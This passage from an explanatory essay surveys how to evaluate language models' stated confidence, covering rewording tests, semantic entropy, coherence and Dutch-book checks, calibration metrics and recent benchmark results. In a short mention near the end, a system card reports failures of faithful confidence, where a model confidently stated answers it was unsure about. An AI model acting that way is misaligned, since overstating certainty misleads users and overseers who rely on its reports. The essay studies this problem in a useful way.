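The scores for robustness to rewording and for stability across equivalent answers are each 1 minus a typical spread of the confidence figures, so a perfect score is 1. The sensitivity score measures how much more the figures differ between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. On PopQA, a dataset of trivia questions, stated confidence scored 0.98 for robustness, 0.98 for stability and 0.07 for sensitivity, with a calibration error of 61 percentage points.

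A user who rewords the *Fight Club* question several times and gets a confidence of 90 each time has learned very little about whether to trust that figure, because a model that always writes 90 would give the same result. Getting 90 for one wording and 40 for another would be more informative, since the two figures cannot both be well chosen for the same answer given the same information.

The high stability score does not necessarily conflict with Kim and Kang's finding that the form of an answer matters. Xia and colleagues compared different wordings that the model had produced itself, while Kim and Kang took theirs from a list that included forms the models rarely used.

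### When ignoring the answer does no harm

Suppose a user finds that the model states 90 per cent confidence whether the answer is Fincher or Tarantino. The figure then gives her no reason to prefer one answer to the other. This defeats her inference from "the model is 90 per cent confident in Fincher" to "Fincher is probably right", at least if the inference relied on the figure being an assessment of that answer. She doesn't need to know which man directed the film, only that they didn't both direct it.

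The 90 could still be accurate. Some questions are easier than others, and a figure that depends only on the question could reflect how often the model gets such questions right. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which each question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is correct with probability 1 − d. An estimator that always outputs 1 − d doesn't use the answer, so its sensitivity is zero, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83.

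P(IK), short for "I know", is a real method that comes fairly close to this ideal. It is a probe that reads the network's activations at the end of the question, before the model has produced any answer. Its sensitivity was 0.00 on both datasets in the table, as expected, but it did better than the models' stated confidence. The figures are averages over the models, with calibration error in percentage points.

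| Dataset and method | Calibration error | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, P(IK) | 6 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| SciQ, stated confidence | 15 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| PopQA, P(IK) | 8 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| PopQA, stated confidence | 61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The appendix to *ADVICE* also reports that training Gemma to base its confidence on its answer raised its calibration error on SciQ from 4.9 to 14.2 points. SciQ is a set of science questions that the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The untrained Gemma mostly stated high confidence and was mostly right, so its confidence was about right on average. But its AUROC was 0.503, so its confidence did not help identify its mistakes.

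Whether this insensitivity matters depends on how the user wants to use the confidence figure. If she asks many questions and wants to estimate how many of the model's answers will be right, a figure based on difficulty may work well. If she wants to mark contestants' answers in a film quiz, the same figure would be useless, because the model would give every answer to an easy question an equally high mark. It would also be useless for choosing between two answers the model gave to the same question.

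Even in the favourable case, she needs evidence that the confidence figures track how difficult the questions are. The swap test has removed one reason to trust the figures without providing another, but a calibration test on similar questions could provide one.

### When confidence changes for the wrong reasons

Sensitivity is only weak evidence that a model's confidence is warranted, even if insensitivity can defeat a claim to warrant. In Kim and Kang's results, for example, the models' confidence fell sharply for answers to unrelated questions, so a test that used only absurd alternatives would have found high sensitivity. But the models might have been reacting only to whether the answer was the right kind of answer for the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which uses answer substitution to find the parts of a network that produce stated confidence, reports that replacing one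 wrong answer with another plausible wrong one shifted a small model's confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct answer.

Changing the evidence instead of the answer gives a similar result. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of supporting text, including the dataset's original explanation, the same explanation with about half its sentences removed, a version with its sentences replaced by conflicting ones, and an explanation for a different question. The table gives GPT-3.5's average stated confidence and accuracy, in per cent, on SciQ and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

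| Supplied text | SciQ confidence | SciQ accuracy | GSM8K confidence | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67 | 74 | 8 |
| Original | 94 | 84 | 100 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 93 | 77 | 96 | 67 |
| Conflicting | 83 | 57 | 93 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 71 | 53 | 77 | 7 |

With the original explanation, confidence and accuracy rose together, as one would hope. But on the mathematics problems, a misleading explanation raised confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. The text clearly affected the model's confidence, but seemingly just because it looked like a solution. GPT-4o did better, since its confidence fell from 92 to 88 per cent, but its accuracy with the misleading text was only 17 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may well be harder to mislead this way.

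Kim, Kim and Thorne assess the models by Bayesian principles, one of which is that irrelevant evidence should not change confidence in a hypothesis. They count the drop in confidence on SciQ from 85 to 71 per cent as a violation. But the principle applies to a fixed hypothesis, and the model's answers may have changed when the text did. Its accuracy also fell by 14 points. If irrelevant text makes a model's answers worse, lower confidence in them is appropriate, although here the calibration error still rose from 18 to 26 points.

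In another condition, the supplied text gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 85 to 97 per cent while its confidence stayed at about 82 per cent, so it was underconfident by the standard of calibration. An evidentialist might think this response was sensible, because a guess is poor evidence even when it is right. Whether such insensitivity counts for or against a model therefore depends on which account of warrant one accepts.

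Responding to the right sort of evidence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In another experiment, both models were more confident when given texts that cited more reputable sources or gave more detail than when given vaguer or anonymous ones, but they answered less accurately.

### Tracing confidence to training examples

Training data shape a model's confidence, as the prompt does. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace stated confidence back to those data. Their method, TracVC, retrieves ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for confidence and the figure the model gave. It then estimates each document's influence by comparing gradients. A document gets a high score if the changes that would make the model better at predicting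 that document are similar to those that would make it better at predicting the test exchange.

The researchers compared every document in the first group with every document in the second and divided the first group's wins by the second's. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data, and 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Documents about the subject matter therefore won about 59 per cent of comparisons for the smaller model and 44 per cent for the larger. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

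The hypothesis is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers acknowledge that scores of this kind can be noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without a document. Retrieval by shared words can also miss relevant documents. When the researchers deleted the stated confidence from the test exchange and recalculated the ratios, they got 1.41 and 0.75, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But if the scores are nearly the same without the confidence figure, they may mostly reflect the rest of the exchange and be little help in explaining why the model wrote 90 instead of 60.

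## Consistency and coherence as tests without an answer key

A user without an answer key can still compare a model's outputs with one another. She can ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree, or ask logically related questions and check whether the stated confidence levels are consistent with one another.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Suppose a model answers the *Fight Club* question ten times, naming Fincher six times, Tarantino three times and Coppola once. Its sampling agreement is 60 per cent. The agreement would also be 60 per cent if the last four replies named four different people, although the answers would then be more scattered. Semantic entropy distinguishes these cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

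1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" share a group. GPT-3.5 judged the entailments.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

(This is the simpler of their two versions. The other also uses token probabilities and performs about equally well.)

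For groups of six, three and one, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With four different names in the last four replies, it would be 1.23. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30.

Grouping answers by meaning involves some judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

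Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy, which uses no answer key, had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier they trained on the models' hidden states using an answer key scored 0.687.

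### How the method has held up

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still called semantic entropy state of the art, though it requires a lot of compute. In Podolak and Verma's test of DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.56 for confidence stated without reasoning. But about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.72 overall and 0.84 on factual questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.89.

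Semantic entropy looks weaker in results from 2026. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored 0.595 alone, while a combination of 31 features that included it reached 0.825. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) report 0.590 for semantic entropy in a pilot with Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical exam questions. Simple agreement among eight samples did better, with a median of 0.71 across six pairings of a benchmark with either Gemini or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of semantic entropy.

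Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, testing three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives average AUROC. The combined score is the mean of agreement and stated confidence.

| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
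| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Agreement between runs did slightly worse than stated confidence on average, but better on some subjects, including law. One possible reason is that a reasoning model can consider and discard several answers within a single run, so its doubts may not show up as disagreement between runs. The success of combining the two signals suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

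### Why agreement predicts correctness

Agreement is evidence of correctness on the assumption that a model's wrong answers usually vary from sample to sample. A question like "Who directed *Fight Club*?" has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned the name from many texts will give it nearly every time, but one that is guessing may name a different plausible director on each run.

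Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every sample. On 30 others it gives a different wrong answer each time, and on the last 10 it repeats the same wrong answer. The samples all agree on 70 questions, and the model is right on 60 of those, or 86 per cent. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.875, because it ranks the 30 scattered errors below every right answer but ranks the 10 repeated errors level with the right answers. As with the label-free accuracy estimates discussed earlier, these figures depend on an assumption about errors that the outputs don't confirm.

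Under the stricter condition in *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the model's training text matches the real world perfectly and the model reproduces the distribution of that text without bias. No model meets this condition, but for ranking answers it is enough that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

### Errors that repeat

A model that has picked up a common misconception may answer "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia. Ten samples of "Sydney" have an entropy of zero, just as ten samples of "Canberra" would. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

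Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples, at temperature 0.5, all had the same meaning. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. Token probability also did poorly on these errors, with scores from 0.46 to 0.63, which is more informative because token probability isn't part of the definition.

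How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12 per cent of its errors on one dataset. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew to about 70 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

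Agreement may therefore be a worse guide to which answers are wrong in better models. Suppose a larger version of the model in the 100-question example correctly answers 20 of the 30 questions on which the smaller one guessed. It gives 80 right answers, 10 scattered errors and 10 repeated ones. Accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the AUROC of agreement falls from 0.875 to 0.75. This could partly explain the weaker results on recent models, although the benchmarks differ too.

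Asking a second model can help catch errors that the first one repeats. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent. But the errors that models share presumably include misconceptions common on the web. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of how far models mimic human falsehoods.

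### Training a model to state its agreement

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. It would take less to train a model to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflects what ten samples would show. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. He pre-registered the experiment, filing the plan and the rules for interpreting the outcome before collecting the evaluation data.

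Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. Cacioli planned to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

The experiment failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent. The pre-registered rules therefore required stopping. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low target, so the model could do well in training by writing 95 per cent every time.

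In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled, scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing the questions with the correct targets. The trained model's stated confidence was almost always 5 or 95 per cent. Its answers were correct 22 per cent of the time at 5 per cent confidence and 77 per cent of the time at 95, so the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7 per cent. The result comes from one training run on one small model and needs replication.

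Cacioli calls the training signal self-consistency, but counting correct samples requires an answer key. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times, its agreement is 100 per cent and its count of correct samples is zero. The successful run included 729 questions on which all ten samples were wrong, and each had a target of 5 per cent. If Cacioli had used agreement alone, the target would have been 95 per cent for any of these questions on which the samples all gave the same wrong answer. The AUROC of 0.999 he reports for the ten-sample count is little evidence of how well agreement predicts correctness, because the count already includes the grades.

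### Confidence figures that do not add up

Suppose a model gives 70 per cent confidence to the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and, when asked separately, 60 per cent to the claim that he did not. The two confidences should add up to 100 per cent.

If the model treated its confidence figures as fair prices, it would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if Fincher directed the film, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if he didn't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the model spends $1.30, gets back $1 and loses 30 cents whoever directed the film. If the figures added up to less than 100 per cent, a bookmaker could guarantee the model a loss by buying both bets from it.

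Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument assumes degrees of belief are linked to the odds at which someone would bet. One could object that a language model that writes "70 per cent" has not offered to bet on anything.

A second argument appeals to accuracy instead of betting. In 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce proved that, for measures of inaccuracy that meet certain conditions, any incoherent set of confidences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the facts turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sets out the result. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, confidences of 55 and 45 per cent are more accurate than the model's 70 and 60. If Fincher directed the film, the total error falls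 from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. If he didn't, it falls from 0.65 to 0.605.

Incoherence also puts a lower limit on miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent confidence to each claim in a set and 60 per cent to each claim's negation. If 70 per cent of the claims are true, only 30 per cent of the negations are, so the second figure is off by 30 percentage points. Whatever share of the claims is true, at least one of the two figures must be off by 15 points or more. Outputs and logic alone can therefore show that some of a model's confidence figures are wrong, but not which ones.

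Passing a coherence test, however, does not show that a model's confidence is justified. A model that gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 95 per cent and its negation 5 per cent passes. As Daoust (2020) points out, a consistent set of beliefs or credences can be entirely false, or improbable on the evidence. Such a set would fail both an evidentialist's standard of warrant and a test against an answer key.

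### Consistency checks for forecasters

Coherence tests suit forecasts because they can be applied before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of logical check to test forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The questions were taken from prediction markets or generated from news articles. The events came after the models' training data ended, but the researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could compare the forecasters' consistency with their accuracy.

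They measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities serve as opening prices in a market where prices move as the trader buys. If the trader moves the price of a true claim from p to p′, she gains ln(p′/p). For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, her best guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

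For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, this comes to about 0.095. The trader moves the prices to 0.555 and 0.445, which add up to 1, and makes the same profit either way. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score roughly 0.01. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057.

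The researchers then correlated each forecaster's average incoherence with its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The table gives the results for five of the checks and for all ten combined.

| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
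| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of its values given B and given not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of ten. The simplest check, negation, had correlations of opposite signs on the two sets of questions. The combined measure did only slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they can help a user choose between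 two models but can't show whether to trust a particular 90% forecast.

A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks without knowing anything about the events. Passing many different checks is harder. The early reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions in both sets.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence itself improves forecasts by building a system that asks GPT-4o-mini logically related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks the system used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other checks. One would expect this if the correction adds no information about the events. For example, someone can change 70 and 60 per cent to about 55 and 45, so that they add up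 to 100, without knowing who directed *Fight Club*.

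## Calibration against known answers, and its limits for a single answer

An answer key supplies the information about the world that consistency tests lack, and so makes a calibration test possible.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 trivia questions, and each gets 700 right.

- Model A states 70 per cent confidence every time.
- Model B states 90 per cent on 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40 per cent on the other 400, of which 160 are right.

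Both models are calibrated, but only Model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. If she checks the 400 answers to which B gives 40 per cent confidence, she finds 240 of its 300 mistakes. With Model A she would have to choose 400 answers at random, and would find about 120 mistakes.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers (vertical axis) against stated confidence (horizontal axis). A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A has one point on it, at 70, and Model B has two, at 40 and 90. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. If only 480 of B's 600 answers at 90 per cent had been right, the point at 90 would have a height of 80, below the diagonal.

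Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Models A and B both have an ECE of 0. With 480 right answers in the larger group instead of 540, B's would be 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

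Real methods can resemble Model A. Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of estimating confidence. On the SciQ science questions, a score computed from the network's attention heads had the lowest ECE, at 2 points, but its AUROC was only 0.55, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A probe separated them best, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its ECE was 15 points.

When a model uses many different confidence figures, the researcher has to group similar ones into bins, and wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on 500 answers and gets half of them right, and states 50 per cent on another 500 and gets 90 per cent right. A single bin would show 70 per cent confidence and 70 per cent accuracy, but two bins would show an error of 40 points in each. In practice, the choice of bins may matter less than this example suggests. When Kim and Kang compared the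 ECE of expressed confidence with that of token probability, switching between ways of estimating ECE changed the difference by less than 3 points.

Many models have the opposite problem and use very few confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, report that Qwen3-32B used only eight values on a dataset of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its answers were given a confidence of 95. A user with time to check a third of the answers would have no basis for choosing among the 95s. These ties can also distort comparisons between methods. When the researchers changed how they interpolated between the few available points, sampling agreement dropped from best to worst on a measure of how accuracy rises as one discards the least confident answers.

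### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Lower scores are better. Model A's penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 for each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one, so its score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Model B's average penalty is 0.09 for answers given with 90 per cent confidence and 0.24 for those given with 40 per cent, so its score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15.

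If an answer has probability p of being right, stating p gives the best expected Brier score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, because a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its overall success rate, as Model A does.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

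- Reliability is Σ_k (n_k/N)(c_k − o_k)², where o_k is the success rate of the answers with confidence c_k. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a lower value is better.
- Resolution is Σ_k (n_k/N)(o_k − o)², where o is the overall success rate. It measures how much the success rates differ between levels of confidence.
- Uncertainty is o(1 − o). It depends only on how many answers are right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

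Model B's resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which accounts for its whole advantage over Model A.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B gives 90 per cent confidence to 540 of its 700 right answers and 60 of its 300 wrong ones. The right answer therefore has higher confidence with probability (540/700) × (240/300) = 0.617, and the two tie with probability 0.337. Model B's AUROC is 0.617 + 0.337/2, or about 0.79. Model A's is 0.5 because all its pairs tie.

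Another model, C, gives the same answers as B, but its stated confidence is 99 per cent where B's is 90, and 80 per cent where B's is 40.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Model C | 0.069 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.219 | 21.4 | 0.79 |

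Model C has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE, but it is just as good as B for choosing which answers to check. A developer with the answer key can also easily correct its confidence figures by having software replace every 99 with 90 and every 80 with 40. No such replacement would help Model A, because it gives right and wrong answers the same figure.

### How many answers a test needs

A success rate measured on a small sample can differ noticeably from the true rate. If a model's answers at 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten, the standard error of the success rate over 100 independent answers is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so the measured rate will usually fall within about 6 percentage points of 90 per cent. Narrowing that margin to 2 points takes nearly 900 answers, all at the same level of confidence.

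Very high confidence takes an especially large number of answers to test. To show at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that a model's error rate is below 1 per cent, a researcher needs about 300 answers without a mistake. For an error rate below 0.1 per cent, she needs about 3,000.

Sampling error also makes calibrated models look miscalibrated, because ECE counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in either direction as errors. On 100 answers given at 90 per cent confidence, a calibrated model will show an average gap of about 2.4 points by chance. With ten answers the average gap is about 7 points, so a test that spreads a few hundred answers over many bins will produce a noticeable ECE for almost any model.

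### Early findings

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the probabilities large models assigned to answers could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chat models stated was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was usually too high, though less so in more capable models, and that agreement between samples was a better guide.

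Differences in measurement may partly explain why these findings seem to conflict. Kim and Kang compared expressed confidence with token probability in 20 combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, reading the token probability after a different prompt changed which signal had the lower ECE.

### Frontier models in 2026

Recent models can do well on a short multiple-choice test. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions of four kinds: physical puzzles, exact calculations, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Picking one of the four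 options at random and stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but accuracy also lowers it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 per cent of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent every time. Its actual score was better by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent right and could have scored 0.208 in the same way, but did better by 0.103. Although the two Brier scores are almost equal, the volunteer's confidence figures carried considerably more information about which answers were right.

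The two best models on ConfidenceBench look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, calculates calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 46 per cent of the questions right and a calibration error of 50 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 34 per cent right and an error of 46 per cent. Some of the error may come from the answer key. The same entry cites an estimate by FutureHouse that around 30 per cent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer when the key is wrong looks overconfident.

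Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on two kinds of office work. In a quiz, the models read values off images of charts and sometimes had to reason with them:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3 |

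In a harder test, the models had to search a folder of synthetic financial documents for facts and combine them. GPT-5.6 Sol still stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right only about 82 per cent of the time, while Fable 5 was better calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect match on the quiz may therefore show only that the quiz was easy enough for a model that nearly always states 98 per cent to be right about that often.

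The harder test has only 41 questions. Sánchez ran each three times, but three attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than three separate questions would. He also found two of the questions defective and reports that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

The most severe test used unsolved mathematics problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each with an estimated probability of at least 50 per cent that it could settle the conjecture. The model then tried to settle them, and the researchers had the successful proofs and counterexamples written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They removed problems that were already solved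 or badly stated, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 42 | 52.5 | 4.8 |
| 60–69 | 19 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| 70–79 | 17 | 72.4 | 17.6 |
| 80–89 | 8 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| 90–99 | 1 | 90.0 | 0 |

The model's stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 per cent every time. Applying Murphy's split to the table gives a reliability of about 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09, so miscalibration accounts for most of the score. The model resembles Model C, since its figures were far too high but still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. Trying only the 17 problems rated at 75 per cent or more would have produced four of the nine solutions with about a fifth of the attempts.

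With so few successes, some of them on closely linked problems, the AUROC could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The model was also forecasting whether it would solve each problem, and such forecasts may be harder to calibrate than confidence in an answer it has already given. But the gap isn't explained by the model choosing the problems itself, because a calibrated model would solve 60 per cent of the problems it rates at 60 per cent, whatever happens to those it rates lower.

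Developers' reports often measure something slightly different from calibration. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test of factual knowledge awards a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. Opus 5 averaged 0.49 points per question. It was right 11 per cent more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and wrong 6 per cent more often. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. These scores show whether a model answers when it should, but a user cannot tell from them how often the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are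 right.

The Opus 5 card also has a test called "Overconfidence", which measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. The model did almost perfectly on it. Elsewhere, the card reports a surprising number of failures of faithful confidence, in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### One level of confidence, two success rates

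A single test can also combine groups with very different success rates. Suppose Model B's 600 answers at 90 per cent consist of answers to common questions and answers to rare ones:

| Questions | Answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 490 | 98 |
| Rare | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 600 | 540 | 90 |

The model's confidence of 90 is wrong for both groups. A user who asks who directed *Fight Club* could reasonably be more confident than the model, and one who asks about an obscure silent film should be much less confident. The reliability diagram doesn't show this because all 600 answers contribute to the same point.

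The model's calibration therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a film archive adopts Model B and half of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence concern rare films, only (98 + 50)/2 = 74 per cent of those answers will be right, although the model answers each question as before. Real differences between datasets can be larger. Xia and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence was about four times as high on PopQA as on SciQ.

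Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. With Kim and Kang's original prompt, the average token probability was above the models' accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. When they measured the probability of the same answers after the bare question, the average was below accuracy in 18 of the 20. Prompts can also affect stated confidence, since they influence both the number the model gives and its answer.

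The archive can remedy both problems by testing the model on a sample of the questions it will receive, with the prompt it will have. This gives a better estimate of how often Model B is right on such questions when it states 90% confidence, but the estimate is still an average over many different questions.

### The reference-class problem

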